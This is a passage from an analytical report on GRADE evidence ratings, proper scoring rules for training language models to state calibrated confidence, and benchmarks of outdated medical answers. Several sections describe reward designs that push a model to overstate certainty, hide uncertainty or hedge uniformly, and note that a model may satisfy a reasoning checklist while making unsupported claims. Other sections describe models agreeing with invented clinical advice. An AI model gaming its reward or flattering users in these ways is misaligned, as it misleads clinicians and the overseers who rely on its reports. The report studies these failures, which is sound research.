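That rise suggests that the figures of 0.66 and 0.72 are for the combined judgment of two raters. If so, the usual formula for combining raters implies about 0.49 to 0.56 for a single rater, which is close to the figure from the blinded experiment. The main practical lesson is to average several independent ratings.

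In *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), four experienced reviewers applied GRADE in pairs to their own reviews of treatments for infant bronchiolitis, torn shoulder tendons and pain after hip fracture. Agreement on whether results were precise enough was poor in all three reviews, at 0.18 to 0.21. To rate precision, raters must decide how small a benefit would still matter to patients, and many fields have no accepted answer. The reviewers also disagreed about the lowest ratings. Some thought a single study was enough for a "low" rating and kept "very low" for questions with no evidence. Such differences could help explain why the bottom two levels predict so little.

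More recent work does not show that the problem has gone away. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, had trained assessors rate network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once, partly through indirect comparisons. These are harder to rate than a single pooled result, so agreement of 0.49 to 0.70 is respectable. The ratings took a median of about 2.7 to 8 hours per network.

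Disagreement between raters probably isn't the main reason for the low C-index in the blinded experiment. If a rating has a reliability of 0.56, its correlation with any outcome is at most about three-quarters (the square root of 0.56) of what an error-free rating would achieve. When effects are this small, the amount by which the C-index exceeds 0.5, the level expected by chance, shrinks by roughly the same factor. A rough correction for this would raise the C-index from 0.56–0.58 to about 0.58–0.61, which suggests that even raters who agreed perfectly would have had trouble telling which estimates would change.

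## How would certainty-graded scoring have scored conclusions that later changed?

On the 150 updated Cochrane reviews, a model that expressed some doubt about every conclusion would have scored better than one that was always certain. Most of that improvement comes from expressing any doubt at all. A model that gave every conclusion a 75% chance of holding up, regardless of its certainty rating, would have scored nearly as well as one that made the best possible use of the ratings, and better than one that interpreted the ratings roughly as their users do.

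### Three rewards for the same answer

Consensus-matched scoring has the simplest formula:

Reward = 1 if the answer endorses the accepted conclusion, 0 if it doesn't.

The second reward gives credit for matching the certainty rating. If the levels run from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), one simple version is:

Reward = 1 − |stated level − rated level| / 3.

The third needs a probability *p* that the conclusion will hold, and an outcome *y* from later evidence, which is 1 if the conclusion held and 0 if it changed. Two common formulas are:

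- Brier: Reward = 1 − (*p* − *y*)².
- Logarithmic: Reward = ln *p* if the conclusion held, ln(1 − *p*) if it changed.

The confident 1997 answer about hormones and heart disease scores 1 under the first formula. Under the second, it scores 1/3 because a flat assertion counts as "high" certainty and the evidence warrants "low". Under the third, an answer given with 100% certainty scores 0 with the Brier formula and minus infinity with the logarithmic one, while an answer given with 60% certainty scores 0.64 and −0.92.

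The first two formulas don't contain *y*, so they would have given a model the same reward for each of the 37 Cochrane conclusions that changed as for each of the 113 that didn't, as long as it endorsed the conclusions or repeated their published ratings. Rewarding a model for matching the rating still has some value because it stops the model from presenting weak evidence as settled, but it trains the model to predict what a panel will say about the evidence.

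### Why only the third makes honest probabilities pay

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by misstating their beliefs, and strictly proper if they can expect a worse score by doing so. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this property essential for evaluating forecasts.

The Brier rule has it, and the proof is short. Suppose a model believes that a conclusion has a probability *q* of holding, and states *p*. Its expected penalty is

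*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The model can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. With a real belief of 75%, stating 75% gives an average penalty of 0.1875, while stating 100% or 50% gives 0.25. For the logarithmic rule, the expected reward is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which also peaks at *p* = *q*.

A scoring rule can ask for a probability and still reward overconfidence. A natural-looking alternative would give *p* points when the conclusion holds and 1 − *p* when it changes, where *p* is the stated probability that it holds. A model with a belief of 75% would then expect 0.625 points if it states that belief and 0.75 if it claims to be certain, so training would push it to claim certainty about every conclusion it thought more likely than not to hold.

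The rating-matching formula has a similar weakness. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the panel having rated the evidence moderate and 40% to low. Answering "moderate" earns 0.87 on average and "low" earns 0.80, so the model scores best by always answering "moderate", which hides its uncertainty. A developer could fix this by asking for a probability for each of the four levels and applying a proper scoring rule to those. That would reward the model for reporting its actual probabilities for the panel's rating, but it still wouldn't test whether the model can predict if the conclusion will last.

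### The 150 reviews, scored four ways

*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* supplies both the original ratings and the outcomes. As before, a conclusion held if its direction and statistical significance stayed the same.

The table shows the total Brier penalty, the sum of (*p* − *y*)², at each level for four ways of choosing *p*. The last row uses 86%, 71%, 60% and 33%, the values from the survey ranges that Gartlehner and colleagues found most favorable to the ratings.

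| Stated chance of holding | High (27 held, 2 changed) | Moderate (34, 11) | Low (31, 17) | Very low (21, 7) | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for everything | 2.00 | 11.00 | 17.00 | 7.00 | 37.00 | 0.247 |
| The average rate, 113/150, for everything | 2.78 | 8.31 | 11.53 | 5.25 | 27.87 | 0.186 |
| Each level's own observed rate | 1.86 | 8.31 | 10.98 | 5.25 | 26.40 | 0.176 |
| Ratings as users read them | 2.01 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 10.19 | 31.68 | 0.211 |

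For example, if a low rating is read as 60%, the penalty is 0.40² for each of the 31 conclusions that held and 0.60² for each of the 17 that changed, or 4.96 + 6.12 = 11.08. The mean is the total divided by 150.

Stating the average rate for every conclusion, instead of certainty, saves 9.13 points. Using the ratings as well as possible saves another 1.47, so about 86% of the improvement does not depend on the ratings. A model trained on this reward would probably learn to say "75%" about everything and then improve little further. Any real experiment would have to guard against this kind of hedging.

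The ratings as users read them score worse than the average rate, entirely because of the "very low" level. Reading "very low" as a 33% chance that a conclusion will hold lowers the penalty on the 7 conclusions that changed but raises it by more on the 21 that held. If users read "very low" as 60%, the same as "low", the mean penalty would fall from 0.211 to 0.182, slightly better than the average rate.

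The 33% figure already favored the survey. Using the respondents' minimums directly (86%, 61% and 34%, with the preset 0% for very low) gives a mean of 0.318, which is worse than total certainty. This test is unfair because a minimum is not a best guess, but it shows how badly a developer could go wrong by using survey numbers directly in a reward.

The logarithmic rule ranks the four in the same order. Its mean penalties are 0.528 for each level's own rate, 0.559 for the average rate and 0.605 for the ratings as users read them. Treating every conclusion as certain gets an infinite penalty because at least one conclusion changed.

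### How much of the gain would survive on new reviews?

The 0.176 is too optimistic because the calculation takes each certainty level's observed rate from the same reviews it scores, so the rates fit chance variation in this sample.

One remedy is to predict each review from the other 149. For a high-rated review that held, 26 of the other 28 high-rated reviews held, so the forecast is 93%. For one that changed, 27 of the other 28 held, so the forecast is 96%, and the penalty is larger than before. Doing this for all 150 reviews gives:

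- 0.188 for the average rate.
- 0.185 for the four levels.
- 0.182 for two levels, high and everything else.

The advantage of the four-level scale over the average rate shrinks from 0.010 to 0.003. Two levels do slightly better than four, as might be expected from the C-index, but 150 reviews are too few to be confident in any of these differences.

Weather forecasters would call the average rate a "climatological" forecast, like the historical frequency of rain on a given date. Gneiting and Raftery describe skill scores, which measure how far a forecast gets from such a reference toward perfection. The four levels score about 5% with their own fitted rates and under 2% when each review is predicted from the others. The ratings as users read them score −14%. Skill scores are useful for reporting, but they are generally improper, so a developer shouldn't train on them directly.

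Gneiting and Raftery also warn against comparing scores across different sets of events, because some events are easier to predict than others. This matters a lot for medical reversals, which are much rarer than changes in significance. If a share *c* of conclusions changes, a model that is always certain they will hold has a mean Brier penalty of *c*, and one that always states the average rate has a penalty of *c*(1 − *c*), a difference of *c*². With 37 changes in 150 conclusions, the difference is 0.061. But cardiology panels downgraded or reversed only about 4% of their best-supported strong recommendations. At that rate the difference is 0.0016, so a model would lose almost nothing by being certain of all of them.

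The logarithmic rule penalizes rare confident failures much more heavily. With the same 4% failure rate, a model that always states 99.9% has a mean penalty of 0.277, against 0.168 for one that states 96%. The logarithmic rule therefore looks like the better choice for discouraging overconfidence in conclusions that seldom fail, although it has its own problem when the same reward also covers the answer.

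### Is it fair to score GRADE as a forecast?

Defenders of GRADE can object that it was never meant to predict which results would later be reversed. Raters judge whether the true effect lies in a range or beyond a threshold. In *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*, Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues (2017) show how much the rating depends on which of these raters choose.

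The main example concerns how long patients with stents in their heart arteries should take two anti-clotting drugs. Nine trials with 28,088 patients suggest that the longer course causes 2 extra deaths per 1,000 patients each year, with an interval from 0 to 4. A reviewer who asks whether the effect on deaths is small can rate the certainty high, because even 4 in 1,000 counts as small here. A guideline panel weighing all the outcomes would rate the same evidence lower, because it would recommend the longer course if the true number were 0 and advise against it if the number were 4.

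Now suppose a new trial moves the estimate to 1 extra death, with an interval that includes a slight benefit. A backtest based on statistical significance would record a change and count the reviewer's high rating as a failure. But the reviewer rated the claim that the effect is small, and that claim would still look right.

The defense is even stronger for low ratings. A single small trial in which everyone knew who got the treatment can come close to the truth by luck. Raters were right not to trust such a trial, and later confirmation of its result doesn't make the trial any better. Someone else, not the raters, gave the result a 33% chance of surviving. Hultcrantz and colleagues mention Bayesian statistics as an alternative that would put probabilities on such claims, but they set it aside because guideline developers seldom use it.

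A conclusion can also hold up through repeated updates and still be false. Suppose several updates to the observational evidence on hormones had each confirmed the benefit to the heart before the 2002 trial overturned it. A model that was 60% confident in the benefit throughout would lose 0.16 at each update and 0.36 at the trial, while a model that was always certain would lose nothing until the trial and then lose 1. With four confirming updates before the trial, each model would lose a total of 1. A reward based on survival can therefore favor misplaced confidence until someone runs the decisive trial.

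However, many people who use GRADE treat its ratings as forecasts. Evans and colleagues take the definition of certainty to imply that estimates close to the truth will stay stable as evidence accumulates. *Synergy or Dominance?*, a 2026 meta-analysis of caffeine and carbohydrate in exercise, mixes the newer and older wordings. It defines certainty as closeness to the true effect, then explains each level by how likely new studies are to change the estimate. *Social and behavioral interventions for improving quality of life*, a review of support for people with HIV, has the most explicit criteria, in which the top level means that "another study would not change the conclusions".

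Even the official guidance relies on experience of how findings change later. Hultcrantz and colleagues tell raters to distrust large effects from small samples because such effects typically shrink or disappear as data accumulate.

The defense seems right about low ratings but much weaker about high ones. If raters are justified in thinking an estimate is close to the truth, large new trials should usually produce similar estimates. High ratings should therefore predict stability, and in the Cochrane data they mostly did.

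This suggests that a training reward should score the certainty rating and the probability separately. A grader could check a model's account of the evidence (say, "low certainty, because nobody randomized the patients") against what was known at the time, and apply a proper scoring rule to the model's stated probability that the conclusion will hold. The model could then call the evidence weak and still give the conclusion a 70% chance without being penalized for inconsistency.

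### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can already train a language model with a proper scoring rule. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic rule. Its model answers a question and then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is ln *p* for a right answer and ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one, where *p* is the stated confidence as a probability, kept slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the penalty stays finite. Training adjusts only the confidence, so the reward gives the model no incentive to change its answer.

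Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy after sorting answers into groups by confidence. On trivia questions, training cut this error from 0.35 to 0.02 for a model that is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The C-index, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%.

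The trivia training also carried over to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and the C-index rose from 0.51 to 0.66, while accuracy stayed about the same at 52%. The training carried over less well to a test of common sense, where the C-index improved but calibration error did not.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the answer and the confidence together, using a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. Its reward is

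1 − (*p* − 1)² for a right answer, and −*p*² for a wrong one.

The score is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty. If a model's answer has a probability *q* of being right and the model states *q* as its confidence, its expected score is *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*². This is more than 0 for any answer that could be right, and it grows with *q*. A model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, avoids any penalty but scores exactly 0. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its real probability.

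Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic rule doesn't work here. With one point for correctness, the expected reward for an honest attempt is *q* + *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.5 that is −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer given with zero certainty scores higher, at 0. This holds for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the answer first. A developer who wants the logarithmic rule's heavy penalty for rare failures would have to do the same, or cap the penalty and give correctness enough weight to exceed it.

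In the main experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers had removed some of the paragraphs it needed. Ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, left a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR left an error of 0.03 with almost the same accuracy (62% against 63%). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error on the original task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

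MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* reports that ordinary training makes calibration worse. That is true on the six other sets, where calibration error was 0.40 before training. On the task the model practiced, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, apparently because the model got more answers right while still giving almost 100% confidence on every answer. Its mean Brier score was also 0.37, the same as its error rate, as it would be for a model that always gave 100% confidence.

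RLCR's Brier score on that task was 0.21. A model with the same 62% accuracy would score 0.38 if it always gave 100% confidence and 0.24 if it always gave 62%. So about 85% of RLCR's improvement over constant certainty could be had by always giving 62%, which is close to the split in the Cochrane reviews. The calibration result is impressive, but the separation between correct and incorrect answers improved more modestly, with a C-index of 0.69.

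*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward. It keeps the correctness-minus-Brier formula and also uses the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning.

### Rewarding the appraisal itself

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards the steps a model takes to reach a medical answer. The model can search a collection of medical texts before it answers. A second AI model checks each step against up to five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and assessing the overall decision. The checklist started with 26 yes-or-no criteria and has 15 after automatic pruning and a medical expert's final edit. The reward compares each step with other steps the model took in similar situations, so a good search can earn credit even if the final answer is wrong.

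Across seven medical benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters to 61.2%, from 56.5% with a reward for final answers only. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy rose to 47.8% from 41.0%. The larger model's appraisal score rose from 26 out of 100 before training to 48.5. When the researchers removed the appraisal criteria from the smaller model's reward, its appraisal score dropped by 9 points, which suggests that the model learned appraisal from those criteria.

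This is the closest of the three methods to certainty-graded scoring, but Zhang and colleagues define appraisal as judging whether evidence is relevant and supports the claim. That definition overlaps with what GRADE calls indirectness but doesn't clearly cover risk of bias, imprecision or publication bias, and the method doesn't require a certainty level. They also acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the checklist while making unsupported claims.

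### Calibrated to which answer key?

All three methods take the correct answer from an existing key. Bani-Harouni and colleagues count a trivia answer as right if its words overlap enough with the dataset's answer, and a MedQA answer as right if it matches the exam key. Damani and colleagues require an exact match on their main task and use an automatic checker for mathematics. FaithMed's final reward depends on the answers to medical exam and calculation questions, and its checklist reflects what clinicians consider good reasoning.

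This is harmless for trivia and mathematics, where new evidence rarely changes the answer. But a medical exam key records accepted practice, so a model calibrated to it is calibrated to a consensus that later trials may overturn.

Suppose a model answers 100 exam questions about treatments, states 95% confidence each time, and matches the answer key on 95, so its calibration against the key is perfect. If later trials overturn 10 of those 95 answers and vindicate none of the other 5, the model was right only 85 times, and its stated confidence was 10 points too high. Training would not have revealed this error, because the reward never included the later trials. A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its actual chance of matching whatever the developer uses as the outcome, which here was medical opinion at the time.

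Under FaithMed, the two goals could even conflict. If the correct answer on a 1997 exam was to recommend hormones for preventing heart disease, a model that appraised the observational studies carefully and then declined to recommend the treatment would earn credit for its appraisal but lose credit for its answer. The step-by-step part of the reward has a weight of only 0.05 relative to the final answer, so the lost credit would probably outweigh the credit earned.

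Either confidence method would become a test of the third reward if the developer changed only the answer key, from "matches the accepted answer" to "held up when later trials arrived". Later trial results exist only for past conclusions, which a current model may already have read about.

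## Can language models state how strong medical evidence is, and do they repeat outdated conclusions?

A researcher asked 22 language models to grade the evidence behind medical claims, and the models did no better than guessing, although most of the grades in that test would have been nearly impossible to infer from the claims. Models do repeat some outdated conclusions, but in a benchmark built from real guideline changes, they chose the current recommendation far more often than the old one. Existing tests don't show whether rewards contributed to the outdated answers.

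### Asking models for a grade

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, collected 45,134 short medical claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 had a grade on a four-level scale from high to very low. The study tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had to rate 3,093 graded claims on the same scale.

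The median model gave the right level 22.2% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. That figure covers 16 models and excludes six that gave nearly the same answer every time or ignored the required format. Adding eight graded examples to the prompt didn't help, and the median was 21.8%. The median rank correlation between the stated and assigned grades was −0.03, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

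Tayebi Arasteh then looked for the grade in the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A simple classifier learned to predict each claim's grade from the activations at the end of the claim. AUROC is the C-index applied to one level at a time, for example to low-graded claims against all the others. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the four levels, had a median of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

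Tayebi Arasteh concludes that models contain information about evidence strength that their stated grades don't reflect. The classifier's median accuracy was 47%, about 25 percentage points above that of the stated grades. That gap is misleading, because always answering "low" would have scored 48.5% (1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had a low grade). The classifier could learn how common each level was from its 14,425 graded training claims. The models had no such information, since their eight examples included two from each level. Rank correlation is a fairer comparison, and the classifier's was 0.34, so it did recover some information that the stated grades lacked.

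### The signal is mostly vocabulary

A second classifier, which used only the words and letter sequences in each claim, reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the best result from any of the 22 models' activations (75.7). Combining the two did worse than using the words alone. After Tayebi Arasteh statistically removed what the words could predict, the remaining correlation between activations and grade was 0.11 and not significant in any model.

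The signal also didn't carry over between grading systems. The grades came from three main systems, and a classifier trained on two scored 52.0 on the third, about chance. Scores across medical topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores came from topics whose claims nearly all had the same source, so the classifier could do well by recognizing the source.

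Larger models didn't have a more readable signal either. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the most readable signal, and models trained for step-by-step reasoning had the least readable. If the activations contained a real judgment of the evidence, it should probably have been clearer in more capable models, although a simple classifier may also have more trouble reading a large model's activations.

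Tayebi Arasteh suggests using the signal to flag weakly supported claims for a clinician to review. The median classifier sorted claims into weak and stronger with 70.6% accuracy. But 73% of the test claims had a low or very low grade, so flagging every claim would have been slightly more accurate. The classifier still ranks claims better than chance, with an AUROC of 69.2, which could help a clinician who has time to check only a few. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that a plain text classifier would do about as well.

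### Most of the grades aren't GRADE ratings

The models' poor stated grades are less worrying because most of the correct answers are not GRADE ratings. Of the 20,611 correct grades, 19,870 (96%) come from Trialstreamer, a database that software compiles from reports of randomized trials. The software estimates the probability that each trial has a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by this estimate and called the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low".

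GRADE raters judge all the evidence on a question, not just one trial's risk of bias, and they don't rate it relative to the evidence on other questions. Under the quarter system, a quarter of the trials would be rated "very low" even if every trial in the database were excellent.

The models were also given only the claim. In one example, which Tayebi Arasteh edited lightly, polished surfaces were insignificantly rougher than glazed ones, and the grade is "very low". The claim doesn't include how the researchers assigned the samples or who measured the roughness, so even an experienced GRADE rater would have to guess. The word classifier presumably did better because some topics and phrasings are more common in trials that the software scores badly.

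The test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could grade a body of evidence it can read. It does support a narrower warning against trusting the grade one of these models gives to a claim presented without its evidence.

The smaller sources have problems too. The US Preventive Services Task Force gives letter grades to its recommendations, and Tayebi Arasteh converted these into levels of certainty. Both D (advice against a service) and I (insufficient evidence) became "very low". But a panel can be quite sure that a service doesn't help. Older grading systems cause the same confusion between certainty and strength of recommendation.

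Tayebi Arasteh did not test closed models, which outsiders can use only through an interface, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026. Commercial products already grade evidence. In July, OpenEvidence (2026), which makes a medical search engine for clinicians, launched EvidenceGrade, a feature that grades the evidence behind each answer from A to D. Its announcement contains no accuracy figures. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, current guidelines with strong recommendations can receive an A, so this system may also mix the two scales.

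### How 395 reversals all came to be rated high

The labels on medical reversals are the most important in this collection for a backtest. Tayebi Arasteh took 395 of the 396 reversals in the catalogue that Herrera-Perez and colleagues published in 2019, marked each as false, and gave each an "apparent pre-reversal grade".

According to the paper's supplement, the earlier evidence was graded high by default unless the catalogue supplied a different grade. The catalogue doesn't record how certain the earlier evidence was, so all 395 reversals are rated high without anyone having examined the earlier trials.

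Tayebi Arasteh used medical reversals because separating certainty from truth required claims that were well supported but false, and almost nothing else in the collection fit that description. Tayebi Arasteh also set aside the comparison of true and false claims at the high certainty level, because all but one of the false claims are reversals and a classifier could tell them apart from the true ones by source.

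A backtest, though, must first measure what share of overturned practices had low ratings beforehand, and these labels set that share to zero by defaulting to high certainty. Even compression stockings after a stroke would count as high-certainty. The default would also have rated all seven of the gastroenterology recommendations that trials overturned as high-certainty, which no rater is likely to have done.

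The labels distort the share for high-graded claims even more. Of the collection's 513 high-graded claims, 396 (77%) are marked false, whereas only 7% of the high-certainty Cochrane results changed. A model trained on Tayebi Arasteh's labels to predict failure would learn to treat a high rating as a sign of failure.

Another problem is that Tayebi Arasteh describes each reversal claim as the belief held before the reversal, but the example printed in full also includes the trial that overturned it. The example begins with the World Health Organization's support for locked pesticide boxes in farming areas. It then describes a trial in Sri Lanka with more than 53,000 households, in which the boxes did not reduce self-poisoning (293 cases per 100,000 with boxes and 318 without), and ends by calling this a reversal. The expected answer is "high", so a model that read the paragraph and doubted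 the boxes would be marked wrong.

Reversal claims are also easy to spot, with a median length of 130 words compared with 9 for claims from the Preventive Services Task Force. They make up about three-quarters of the high level, and the average AUROC gives that level the same weight as the others. If the classifier identified high-graded claims almost perfectly, the other three levels would need an AUROC of only about 62 each to produce the average of 71.8. That would fit another of Tayebi Arasteh's results, a median AUROC of 59.9 within a single source.

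The methods section describes a planned test, directly relevant to lock-in, of whether the classifier's reading of an overturned practice matched the evidence from before or after the reversal, given when each model's training text ended. The paper reports no result for this test. If all the claims include the later trial, they could hardly have supported one, because the model's input would contain the newer evidence regardless of when its training text ended.

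### Three meanings of "outdated"

Three benchmarks come closer to measuring lock-in, which concerns the conclusions a model's answers support after the evidence has changed. They differ in how they define an outdated answer.

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions, from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published since 2000. A language model turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. For 1,535 questions, Cochrane had published more than one version of the review. The verdict changed in 512 of these, which form a second set, MedChangeQA. Two annotators checked and corrected those 512 verdicts. For each question in MedChangeQA, the outdated answer is the most recent earlier verdict that differs from the current one.

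Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, took 195 current recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines and invented a contradictory version of each to serve as the outdated answer, for example by changing an age limit or swapping one drug for another. A language model then placed each version in 11 clinical scenarios, some of which included a bias such as a patient's self-diagnosis. The resulting benchmark, first called DriftMedQA and later ConflictMedQA, has 4,290 scenarios.

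The third benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, comes from *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) and uses real guideline changes. The team used language models to find older and newer guidelines by the same organization on the same topic, then to extract the differences. This produced 721 multiple-choice questions, each offering the new recommendation, the old one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

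| Benchmark | Outdated answer | How often models accepted it | How often without any knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChangeQA (Vladika and colleagues) | An earlier Cochrane verdict | 32–41% (eight models) | 33% by guessing, 46% by always answering "not enough information" |
| ConflictMedQA (Wu and colleagues) | Invented advice | 20–72% (seven models) | 50% by guessing, 100% by always agreeing |
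| TempoMed-Bench (Guan and colleagues) | An earlier guideline's advice | 8–27% (14 models) | 20% by guessing |

### On changed verdicts, models were close to guessing

Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight models they tested rely on outdated knowledge. The models, released between August 2023 and January 2025, had to answer from memory. They gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers, but random guessing among the three possible verdicts would give it in 33%.

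Recall, the share of questions with a given verdict that a model gets right, shows the same pattern. Any model that ignores the question averages 33% across the three verdicts. Average recall ran from 35% to 40% when the researchers treated the outdated verdicts as correct, and from 31% to 39% when they used the latest ones. Six of the eight models scored higher on the outdated verdicts, which suggests a slight lean toward older conclusions. But recall was close to 33% on both sets, so the models mostly failed to identify either verdict.

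Even the slight lean could have another cause. The outdated verdict was "not enough information" in 237 of the 512 questions, while the latest verdict was "not enough information" in 160. A model that always gave that answer would therefore match the outdated verdict 46% of the time and the latest one 31% of the time. It would look more outdated than any of the eight models, even though it used no remembered conclusions. A model that always answered "supported" would match the outdated verdict 30% of the time and the latest one 43% of the time, so it would look current. Caution can therefore look like old knowledge on this measure, which would be a serious flaw in a test of certainty-graded scoring.

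The published totals also show that few of the changes could be medical reversals. Every verdict in the set changed, so all 237 questions that started at "not enough information" moved to supported or refuted. Another 160 moved from supported or refuted to "not enough information". The remaining 115 switched between supported and refuted. Only those that went from supported to refuted look much like a medical reversal, and the totals don't show how many there were. Some treatments that went from supported to "not enough information" may also have fallen out of use, but a loss of confidence is weaker than a finding that a treatment doesn't work.

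One typical change concerns long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. In 2011 the Cochrane team called for larger and better trials. By 2019 it concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk of further infections, though the benefit may be small. The benchmark records this as a change from "not enough information" to "supported". A model that answered "they may help a little, but the evidence is uncertain" would have been roughly right in both years, but none of the benchmark's three verdicts matches that answer.

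### Agreeing with advice that nobody gave

Wu and colleagues found that models are much better at accepting current advice than at rejecting its opposite. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the invented ones. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 28%. Ministral-8B, a smaller model, rejected 80%. GPT-4o had the highest average of the two rates, at 65%. A model that agreed with everything would average 50%.

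A language model may accept an invented recommendation because it tends to agree with whatever a scenario proposes, or because it misses a small change in a threshold. Either failure would be dangerous in a clinic, but neither is lock-in, because no earlier evidence supported the advice and training is unlikely to have rewarded it. The model can't be repeating an old guideline unless the researchers happened to reproduce one.

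The same researchers also gave models the relevant current guidance along with the scenario. This helped them accept current advice but had mixed effects on whether they rejected the invented versions. Llama-3-8B contradicted itself more often. Among pairs where it endorsed at least one version, the share where it endorsed both rose from 45% to 70%.

### Models know the new guideline better than the old one

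Models do better when tested on real guideline changes. In Guan and colleagues' main test, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation in 71% of answers and the outdated one in 15%. All 14 models chose the current recommendation at least about twice as often as the outdated one. The smaller models also chose the other two wrong answers more often than the larger models did, so some of their outdated choices were probably guesses.

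These results don't rule out lock-in on medical reversals, because the benchmark doesn't separate reversals from replacements. A guideline change prompted by a new drug, as in the obesity example that Guan and colleagues use to introduce the problem, would be a replacement. A model may easily learn about a new drug and still recommend an old practice that failed.

The same study also tested models on what older guidelines had recommended, naming the guideline's year in the question. Their accuracy on these historical questions was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on questions about current guidelines. In the part of the study that tested search tools, GPT-5 without any tools answered 79.7% of the current questions and 37.7% of the historical ones correctly. One set of search tools raised these scores to 85.3% and 51.9%, while another lowered the current score to 76.6% and raised the historical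 score to 43.6%.

Poor recall of old guidelines is nearly the opposite of lock-in, but it is still a problem for backtests that tell a current model to answer as if the year were 1997.

Guan and colleagues checked whether models knew when a recommendation had changed. They asked about the old and new versions for every year from 2000 to 2026. A perfect model would accept the old version until the new guideline appeared, then switch. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases (consistent with 2 of 55), and 78% of its answer patterns fit no sensible description. This standard is strict because each case involves 54 answers. If the scoring allowed no mistakes, a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get a perfect pattern in only about 6% of cases. But GPT-5 placed the switch in clearly the wrong year in another 5.5% of cases, and in 12.7% it accepted the new version and rejected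 the old one for every year, including those before the change.

### Old text or old rewards?

There is some evidence that old training text contributes to outdated answers. Average scores on MedRevQA were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Guan and colleagues found a similar gradual decline for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training text ended. Missing text can't fully explain a decline that starts years before that date. Both teams suggest that older findings are more common in the training text because people have had longer to cite and repeat them. Neither study rules out the possibility that newer questions are also harder.

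Vladika and colleagues could check this explanation for one model, OLMo 2, because its developers publish its training text. Titles of older Cochrane reviews appear in that text more often than titles of newer ones. The text includes all the reviews in the benchmark, so OLMo 2 was probably trained on both the old and new versions of most changed conclusions. Yet it gave the outdated verdict in only 32% of its answers, the lowest share of the eight models and about what guessing would produce. The older reviews' greater frequency therefore doesn't seem to have given this model a strong preference for old verdicts, though it may not have learned much from either version.

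The three studies don't isolate the effect of rewards, because none compares models that had the same training text but different rewards. Most of the models in these benchmarks had further training after learning from text, so either stage could have caused an outdated answer.

A small part of Wu and colleagues' study comes closest to a reward experiment. They trained three models on pairs of answers, one endorsing the current recommendation and the other endorsing the invented version. The method, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable. This training resembles consensus-matched scoring because the preferred answer always agrees with the current guideline. Training continued until each model got all 195 pairs right.

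The researchers then tested the models on the clinical scenarios. Training changed Llama-3-8B's share of contradictory endorsements little, from 45% to 43%. When the trained model also received the current guidance, the share fell to 26%, compared with 70% for guidance without training. For Ministral-8B, training and guidance together reduced the share from 34% to 10%. The scenarios used the same 195 recommendations as the training, so the test measures how well the models applied what they had memorized.

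Training a model to agree with a guideline can therefore make its agreement more consistent, at least when the model is also given the guideline. This is useful as long as the guideline is right. Wu and colleagues did not give the trained models new evidence overturning any of the recommendations, so their experiment can't show whether the models would have kept endorsing the old advice.

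## How can a test set be limited to what was known at the time?

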